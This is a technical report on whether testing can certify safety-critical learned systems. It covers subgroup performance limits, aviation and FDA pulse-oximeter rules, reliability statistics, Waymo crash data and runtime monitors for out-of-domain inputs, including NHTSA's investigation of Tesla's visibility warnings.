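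A group needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% guarantee to give a finite range, and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee. Rounding can also raise coverage more in small groups, so people in them may get wider ranges than they need. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares groups of 32 and 355 people with a target of 90%. By its formula, rounding can add up to 3 percentage points of coverage in the smaller group and 0.3 in the larger.

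The guarantee for each group is also an average over all the calibration samples that developers might have drawn. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), image classifiers had a separate threshold for each group and a coverage target of 90%, but coverage in the worst group averaged 85.6% to 88.4%. Simulations showed that an exactly valid procedure would do about as badly with samples of that size. Each group's coverage varies around the target by chance, and the lowest of several groups usually falls below it. A regulator who wants every group in the finished product to reach 90% must therefore set a higher target or require more data.

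Rarer groups need much more calibration data. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a limit on how far a group's coverage can fall below the target with a given calibration set. In its simplest version, the limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is ten times looser for a group of 1% than for a group of 10%.

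### How the number of tests grows

Acceptance tests have the same problem. An earlier calculation found that about 630 random cases are enough to show that a system's failure probability is below 5%, if the true figure is 2.5% and the developer accepts a 10% chance of failing by bad luck. If testers apply this test to several groups separately, they need 630 cases for each, and a good system has more chances to be unlucky. The table shows how many cases keep its overall chance of passing at 90%:

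| Groups | Chance of passing every test with 630 cases each | Cases per group for a 90% chance | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 630 | 630 |
| 2 | 81% | about 745 | about 1,490 |
| 10 | 35% | about 990 | about 9,900 |
| 72 | 0.05% | about 1,270 | about 92,000 |

Combining just two sexes, four age bands, three skin tones and three camera models gives 72 groups. The totals hold only if testers can recruit equal numbers from each group. If they draw cases at random and the rarest of ten groups makes up 1% of use, they need about 99,000 cases to get 990 from that group.

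Requiring a minimum level of performance for every group is therefore practical only when the list of groups is short. Someone has to choose the groups, and any that nobody thought of remain unprotected.

### Two limits for automatic landing

European rules for automatic landing already combine a limit on the average with a limit for bad conditions. They were written for autopilots in general rather than for learned models. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) requires applicants to consider the aircraft's weight, balance and flap settings, the wind, the signals that guide the landing, and the tolerances of the system itself. Applicants estimate each risk twice. In the first calculation, all of these variables vary as they would in service. In the second, one is fixed at its most adverse value while the others vary as usual. The acceptable probabilities are:

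| Event | Average | One variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1 million (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
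| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

When the adverse variable is wind, applicants adjust the average figure according to how often adverse winds are reported, instead of using the second column.

The second limit matters mainly for rare conditions. If the average risk is 1 in a million, a condition that occurs in 10% of landings already cannot have a risk above 1 in 100,000. For a condition that occurs in 1% of landings, the average alone would allow a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, ten times the second limit.

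EASA also lets applicants use the second column to assess a particular runway. The averages cover all the runways an aircraft might use, but at any one airport the altitude and slope are fixed. People who regularly fly to a difficult airport may therefore face up to ten times the average risk. If a system cannot meet the limits over the full range of a variable, the applicant has to restrict its use, as with a performance envelope.

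The same pattern would suit the braking system. With an average of 2 missed signs in 10,000 and a tenfold allowance, the component could miss at most 20 in 10,000 in the worst condition. The version that misses 38.7% of signs in difficult approaches would fail by a wide margin.

The method works only if applicants know which variables matter and can simulate them. They estimate these small probabilities mainly by simulation, which they validate with a flight programme, typically of about 100 landings. Engineers can simulate how weight and wind affect an autopilot, but it is harder to list and simulate everything that might cause errors in a camera-based system. The rules also fix only one variable at a time, so a dangerous combination of two rare conditions may have little effect on either result.

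### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. According to FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page, the agency warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation and other factors can affect the readings. In 2022 its expert panel found that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin, and that this put those patients at greater risk.

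FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance issued on 7 January 2025, would make this difference part of the test. It recommends a laboratory study in which investigators lower the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers and compare the device's readings with blood samples. The study should have at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs of measurements. Investigators sort participants into three groups on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten levels, and each group should contain at least a quarter of them. The device should then meet three criteria:

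1. The overall error, calculated as a root mean square, is below 3 percentage points of oxygen saturation.
2. The average error differs between any two skin tone groups by less than 3.5 points when the true saturation is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher.
3. The same limits apply to the difference associated with a 100-point change in skin colour, as an instrument measures it where the sensor touches the skin.

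The manufacturer should demonstrate all three with statistical significance, so a best estimate just below a limit is not enough.

A device with seriously uneven accuracy could still meet the first criterion. Suppose its readings are 3 points too high on average for the darkest quarter of participants and correct on average for everyone else, with random errors of about 2 points in all groups. The overall error is √(2² + 0.25 × 3²) = 2.5 points, which is below the limit of 3. But the 3-point difference between groups is twice the 1.5 points permitted at higher oxygen levels, so the device fails the second criterion.

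Both criteria are needed, because the second is also not enough by itself: a device that was equally inaccurate for everybody would pass it. As few as 38 people in a skin tone group can be enough for this test, because each person provides 20 or more readings and the criterion concerns an average error. Investigators would need far more people to show that serious errors are rare in each group.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the manufacturers' trade group AdvaMed thinks the FDA raised its expectations for clinical testing without enough justification. AdvaMed and another trade group also argue that the draft departs from the international standards it cites. The FDA had not finalized the draft as of autumn 2026, and Taylor reports that completing it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

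### Measured gaps in medical AI

Comparable measurements for AI devices are scarce. In the survey of radiology products, few validation studies reported performance by subgroup. In its draft guidance on these devices, the FDA asks for evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, but sets no general numerical limit on how much the benefit can differ between groups.

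In the trial of IDx-DR, an authorised device, investigators found that participants with cloudy or ungradable lenses were much more likely than the others to get no usable result.

Gaps in sensitivity are harder to measure because only patients with the disease count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 87% and 77%, investigators need about 230 patients with the disease in each of two groups. At the trial's disease rate of 24%, that means roughly 950 participants per group, more than the whole trial enrolled. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study the size of this trial therefore doesn't rule out a gap that doctors would want to know about.

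### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about how much extra risk for a few people is acceptable in exchange for less risk for many, which data cannot settle. They also disagree about how much performance differs between groups, which sufficiently large studies could measure. If the differences are small, separate minimums would add cost and little protection. If they are large, the average would be a poor basis for approval, even for someone who wants only to reduce total harm.

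Regulators could test this on devices already in use. They would need each device's error rates, with confidence intervals, for a short list of groups, and the error rates of the care each group would get without the device. They could then apply both rules to the same devices and count how many patients would have been better or worse off under each. For systems that combine several outputs, such as the braking system, the error rates would have to come from complete events rather than single images.

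Some of the data needed to measure performance in particular groups may already exist. The survey of radiology products found hundreds of studies that counted patients by age, sex or ethnicity but did not publish performance for those groups. Many of these samples are probably too small to give reliable results on their own, but investigators could combine results from several studies of the same product.

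## Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

A limit on failures, whether it applies to an average or to each group, protects people only if someone can show that the system meets it. Supporters of statistical certification would show this by random testing. Sceptics accept this for moderate limits but argue that no feasible test could come close to verifying the strictest ones, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

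### The rule of three

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

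p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability.

The aircraft braking system may overlook at most 2 signs in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, its developers need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no misses, which would take a lot of taxiing but not an unreasonable amount. However, a component that overlooks 1 sign in 10,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to about 23,700 encounters, and allowing two raises it to about 31,500.

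For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and nobody could change the software in that time.

### Two arguments from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

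Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether engineers could shorten testing by recording how quickly a program improves as they remove bugs and extrapolating the trend. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

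Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an assessor holds beliefs about and updates with evidence. An assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for T hours without failure should give it a chance of

T ÷ (T + t)

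of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. To justify much more confidence than this, the assessor must have had strong grounds for it before the test.

They did not think the billion-hour target was unreasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

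Others have used these arguments to defend aviation's practice of judging software by the rigour of its development, on the grounds that regulators have to rely on something else if nobody can measure the failure rate. Neither paper endorses that practice. Littlewood and Strigini call it "insufficient", and their reasoning applies to it too. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, even if someone could show that the first ten products had met that target. Butler and Finelli call for "credible" methods of producing reliable software and conclude that experiments cannot determine which method is best at this level of reliability. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems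 that are simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically, which is much harder for a large neural network.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complain that their earlier work has been cited in support of the status quo. They still want regulators to state the probability that a system is safe enough, even when confidence is low. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

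The 1993 arguments hold for black-box tests that start without other knowledge. Three proposals add knowledge from other sources in an attempt to do better.

### Prior evidence combined with tests

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from whatever an assessor can justify believing before the test. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, and if the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those probabilities. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only that the assessor state a confidence θ that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal ε. Their method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

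If testing produces no failures, the least favourable case is that the system either only just meets the goal ε or has a failure rate just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to establish. The odds in favour of the system after n miles are then approximately

θ/(1 − θ) · e^(n(p − ε)).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. They set the limit p at the 2013 US death rate with human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal ε at a hundredth of that. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. The rule of three, which uses no prior evidence, gives 275 million.

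The saving depends entirely on the 90%. Driving could not establish that figure in advance, because testing the engineering goal directly would take about 27 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the figure could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This is plausible if the subsystem detects danger without relying on the learned part, but much less so if it needs the learned part to detect pedestrians.

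A single death can also undo the advantage, raising the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the same formula. A car as safe as intended would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that it is not that safe.

Moving to a new city weakens the evidence as well. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the assessor is 99% sure that it will be at least as safe in the next. The car then needs another 19 million miles there, or 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

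The method is also sensitive to how much detail people record about failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can regain confidence after enough good results, but if the records show that the failure was a false alarm, confidence can drop to zero and stay there. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs may allow that good monitors never raise false alarms, in which case one false alarm proves that this monitor is not good. Adding the belief that every monitor occasionally fails in both ways solves the problem, but that belief needs evidence too. Salako and Muhammad warn that assessors who work from coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions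 even when they think they are being cautious.

### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Most driving is uneventful, so random tests spend most of their time on situations in which almost any system would succeed. In a simulator, testers can choose dangerous situations more often and correct for this afterwards. They draw inputs from an artificial distribution Q(x) in place of the real one, P(x), and give each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x). With e(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average is unchanged:

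failure probability = Σ Q(x) · e(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and that a system is allowed to fail on at most one trip in 100 million. Random testing would take 300 million trips to check this. But if the system handles 3,000 simulated cut-ins without failure, its probability of failing in a cut-in is below about 1 in 1,000, so cut-ins cause at most about one failure in 100 million trips.

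This saves a factor of 100,000 if three things are true. Cut-ins must be that rare, because if they are three times as common, so are the failures they could cause. The simulated cars and sensors must behave like real ones. And the system must not fail in other situations, which is the hardest condition to check for a learned model. If it fails on an odd reflection the testers never thought to simulate, Q(x) is zero for that input and the weighted average leaves out the failure.

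*TeraSim* (2025) shows that a simulator can expose an unsafe system but may leave much of it untested. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the open driving software Autoware Universe crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. That rate is more than enough to reject the system, and measuring it took 936 hours of computing. But the simulator gave the software the true positions of all surrounding objects, so the test covered only its planning, and even a good result would not have shown whether the cameras could recognise a pedestrian in fog.

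Testing can run faster than real time for some systems without a model of traffic. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could check a system that receives one input a day in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way would save little or no time. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in their 2011 article that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct.

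### Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers can also arrange a system so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. If two channels fail independently, each once in 10,000 cases, both fail together once in 100 million. Testers would need only about 30,000 failure-free trials of each channel, compared with 300 million of the pair. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini encouraged such designs by ruling out claims that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand.

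The calculation fails if the channels share errors. In general,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If B fails in a tenth of the cases where A fails, both fail once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli recount, programmers produced 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which makes joint failures more common even if the designers never influence one another. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions independently fails on 1% of those and never on the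 rest. Each version fails on one input in 10,000 overall, but both fail on one in a million, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

Fog and glare are likely to be hard inputs for learned systems. A camera and a radar have different weaknesses, so they should share fewer errors than two neural networks that process the same camera image. People can share these errors too. In Pai's braking example, the pilots are the main safeguard, but low sun that hides a sign from the camera may well hide it from them.

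In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that a system with several different versions is somewhat more reliable than a single version, but it is hard to prove how much more. If the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. To show that joint failures are very rare without assuming that the versions fail independently, testers would have to run the complete system for as long as they would run one with no redundancy. The best case is a backup so simple that engineers can show it has no design errors, and therefore none in common with the main system, although it still depends on its sensors.

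### Driverless miles and crashes

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, the RAND estimate for showing a 20% improvement was about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the safer cars, which is roughly the smallest difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

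At the time, these distances seemed out of reach. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven about 20 million miles by 2020. It now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At about 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

The crash comparisons have become steadily firmer as the mileage has grown. Understanding AI reported 34 crashes with an airbag deployment over 96 million miles to June 2025, where Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 159. Waymo (2026) published reductions for more than 220 million miles through March 2026, and EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided. Together they imply approximately these counts:

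| Crashes over 220 million miles | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. If the human benchmark is right, luck cannot explain the results. Even the top row, with only three crashes, supports a reduction of at least about 84% with 95% confidence. By September the company had driven 271 million miles and reported 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), and again 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

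These are Waymo's own calculations, but other data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

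### What the crash figures show about deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. Human drivers at the national rate would have had only about three deaths over 271 million miles. The estimate of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, whoever is at fault. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million. The estimate also depends on the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate for 2022 at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would reduce the 275 million to about 224 million.

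The 94% reduction does not establish the death rate, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. It would be the same whether each of the three serious crashes in the table had killed someone or none had. The death rate would have been about 1.4 per 100 million miles in the first case, slightly above the national rate for human drivers, and zero in the second.

A fall in injuries is reasonable but uncertain evidence of a proportional fall in deaths. Preventing crashes prevents the deaths they would have caused, but the crashes that remain are a different mix. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. A learned system could also have a rare defect, such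 as failing to recognise a person lying in the road, that occasionally causes a death but so few minor crashes that injury statistics would barely show it.

The results also apply only where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts regard the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data, and the national death rate includes many other roads. The results vary by city, too. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in the insurance institute's study. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths could not show that the cars are less deadly in Austin.

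Even this mileage is far too small to show that a system meets aviation's strictest limit. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles takes about 14 million hours, less than half a per cent of the 3 billion that the rule of three requires. Waymo also collected most of its evidence after it had begun carrying passengers, whereas an aircraft maker needs approval before its aircraft can carry any. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for cases like this, in which a regulator allows a small fleet at first and extends the permitted operation as failure-free miles accumulate. Some passengers still travel before anyone has measured the risk, but the small fleet keeps their number low.

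## Can a system tell when it has left its approved conditions?

Approval for limited conditions protects people only if somebody or something switches the system off when those conditions end. A detector approved under a performance envelope of clear weather and haze must hand over when fog comes in. X-ray software approved for a partial scope must recognise the images it cannot report reliably. A runtime monitor checks during use whether the system is still within its approved conditions, and the fallback is whatever takes over when it is not.

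European aviation guidance already uses the operational design domain of a learned component to set the requirements for monitoring its input data in operation, according to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024). Critics doubt that monitors can detect when a camera system has left its approved conditions, because the monitor often has to interpret the same images as the model and may fail on the same ones.

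### How much fog a monitor must catch

In the earlier weather example, a camera system met its target of 2 wrong outputs in 10,000 once its approval excluded fog. That calculation assumed a perfect monitor. In 10,000 cases, clear weather and haze produce 1.8 errors, and fog would add another 5 if the system kept answering. If the monitor misses a share m of the fog, the failure probability among answered cases is

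(1.8 + 5m) ÷ (0.99 + 0.01m) in 10,000.

If the monitor misses 20% of the fog, the rate is 2.8 ÷ 0.992, or about 2.8 in 10,000, and the system misses the target. To meet the target, the monitor can miss at most 3.6% of the fog (m = 0.036), so it must catch at least about 96%.

This assumes that the model errs as often in the fog the monitor misses as in the fog it catches. A lower figure could be enough if the monitor misses only thin fog, where the model does fairly well, but 96% could be too low if the monitor misses the patches that blind the camera.

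False alarms also matter. Fog makes up only 1% of use, so a monitor that catches 96% of fog cases and wrongly rejects 5% of all others would raise 96 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 cases. More than four in five alarms would be false, and a driver who takes over after each one may begin to respond more slowly.

### What each kind of monitor can miss

The simplest monitors compare measurable conditions with written limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car. It takes readings of rain, light, speed and visibility, and divides fog into five levels, from visibility over 1,610 metres to visibility under 60 metres. A probability model combines these readings with uncertainty about the car's detector and its data to estimate how likely the detector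 is to work correctly at that moment.

Engineers can verify written limits much as they verify ordinary software, but a monitor that checks those limits misses any cause of error that nobody listed. The limits can also be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits with an algorithm that learns from simulated drives, and two of the resulting rules contradict each other. One bars speeds above about 44 km/h in certain light and visibility, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions if the rain is not too heavy.

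Other monitors score how unfamiliar an input is, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. They compare the image, or the values it produces inside the network, with those from the training data. They can detect a problem that nobody listed, but not an error on an input that looks ordinary. A monitor that is itself a neural network also needs approval. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain.

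A monitor can also use the model's uncertainty, such as a low confidence score or disagreement between several models trained for the same task, but this approach misses errors the model makes confidently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. Low uncertainty means only that one known label fits much better than the others, and all of them may be wrong.

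Finally, a monitor can compare the model's output with a second source, such as a radar, a map or the previous image. If the detected runway jumps sideways between two frames, at least one detection is wrong. This check fails when both sources are wrong in the same way, which can easily happen when successive frames have the same glare. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, so a good second source may not exist.

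### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs rely on the assumption that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show exceptions to both parts of this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their image classifiers mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. A model can fail on a familiar image because the image resembles examples of another class.

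A classifier can also be right on unfamiliar inputs, because the features that matter may survive the change. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images by a factor of 2, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all of these images would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. At a factor of 4, accuracy was 37.9% and rejection would make more sense, but there is no obvious threshold between the two cases.

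Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two networks for each. When the images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

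They also found that building the monitor only from training images that the model gets right improves it slightly. For one real monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. With or without this change, about a third of its alarms were false, and the proportion would be higher in ordinary use, where errors are rarer than in these tests.

A regulator still has a reason to care about unfamiliar inputs that the model answers correctly. If nobody has tested the system in snow, its correct answers there do not justify relying on it, and the approval should not cover snow. But the failure probability on the certificate depends on errors, so a manufacturer needs to report both how often the monitor recognises excluded conditions and how many of the model's errors it catches.

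### When detection is possible at all

Developers usually train a monitor only on familiar inputs, because they cannot collect examples of everything that might turn up. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, examines mathematically when this can work. In the paper's setting, unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the model has no label for. Detection counts as learnable if one training method, in every situation within a given range, gets ever closer to the performance of the best available detector as familiar examples accumulate.

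Let R_in be a detector's error rate on familiar inputs, R_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α the weight given to unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable only if, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

lowest value of [(1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out] = (1 − α) · (lowest R_in) + α · (lowest R_out).

In other words, one detector must do as well on both kinds of input as the best detector for each kind alone. This is generally impossible if the two kinds overlap. Suppose that a tenth of clear-weather images and a tenth of fog images show the same uniform grey. A monitor that receives only the image must treat all the grey ones alike, so it either rejects a tenth of the clear images or misses a tenth of the fog. The better choice depends on how common fog is, which can't be estimated from clear images alone. In the weather example, the monitor would have to reject the grey images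 to catch 96% of the fog, and would then raise false alarms on at least a tenth of clear-weather images.

Fang and colleagues prove that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every situation. They also show that learning to detect them can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But they identify practical conditions in which it is possible, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. They expect developers to need different methods for different situations.

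Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal values to pick out images of dogs. When they compared a dog image with an image from a familiar class, the dog image got the higher unfamiliarity score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. Larger models, more data and combinations of several models did not remove the underlying problem.

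Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice and that the existing theory is too pessimistic. They use a weaker definition of learnability, under which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, and detection becomes possible in several cases that the earlier theory ruled out. This helps researchers choose methods, but an assessor still has to test whether a particular product is one of the favourable cases.

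Fog seems to be a hard case for a monitor that uses only the camera, because haze thickens into fog gradually and images near the boundary look alike. A separate instrument that measures visibility avoids much of this problem.

### Three monitors on images of runways

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted limits for an approach. Another checked the image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) against the training images. The third compared values inside the network with those from correct detections. The following rates come from their results:

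| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the network had been right about them. The error rate among accepted images therefore fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting half of the images at random would catch about half of the errors and leave the error rate at about 20.2%. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance. The error rate among the images it rejected was about twice the rate among all images.

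The position monitor's rejections may be correct, since the aircraft was outside its approved conditions. The experiment used a small network, a strict definition of a correct detection and deliberately simple monitors, so better products are surely possible. Dario and colleagues still conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

They then added artificial fog to the test images:

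| Images | Network wrong | Rejected by the image-property monitor | Errors it caught | Errors caught by the internal-value monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 79% | 76% | 22% |
| Dense fog | 29.3% | 95% | 96% | 27% |

The image-property monitor recognised dense fog about as reliably as the weather example requires, but it missed most of the light fog. In each row, the share of errors it caught is close to the share of images it rejected, so it did not help identify which foggy images the network would get wrong.

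The monitor failed to detect a medium level of "frosted blur", which nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6%. It rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as without blur. The blur apparently left the four properties mostly within their normal ranges.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a monitor already in use in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the second stage of the investigation in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million cars.

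NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later version of the monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has concerns about that version too, and is examining six more incidents. Tesla stated in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the effect of glare. But when NHTSA closed the first stage in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated monitor or in which cars.

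A detection rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how often the monitor warned drivers in time. The crashes show how a monitor and a model can fail together. NHTSA reports further crashes in which the monitor failed and the driving software, which depended on the same cameras, also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

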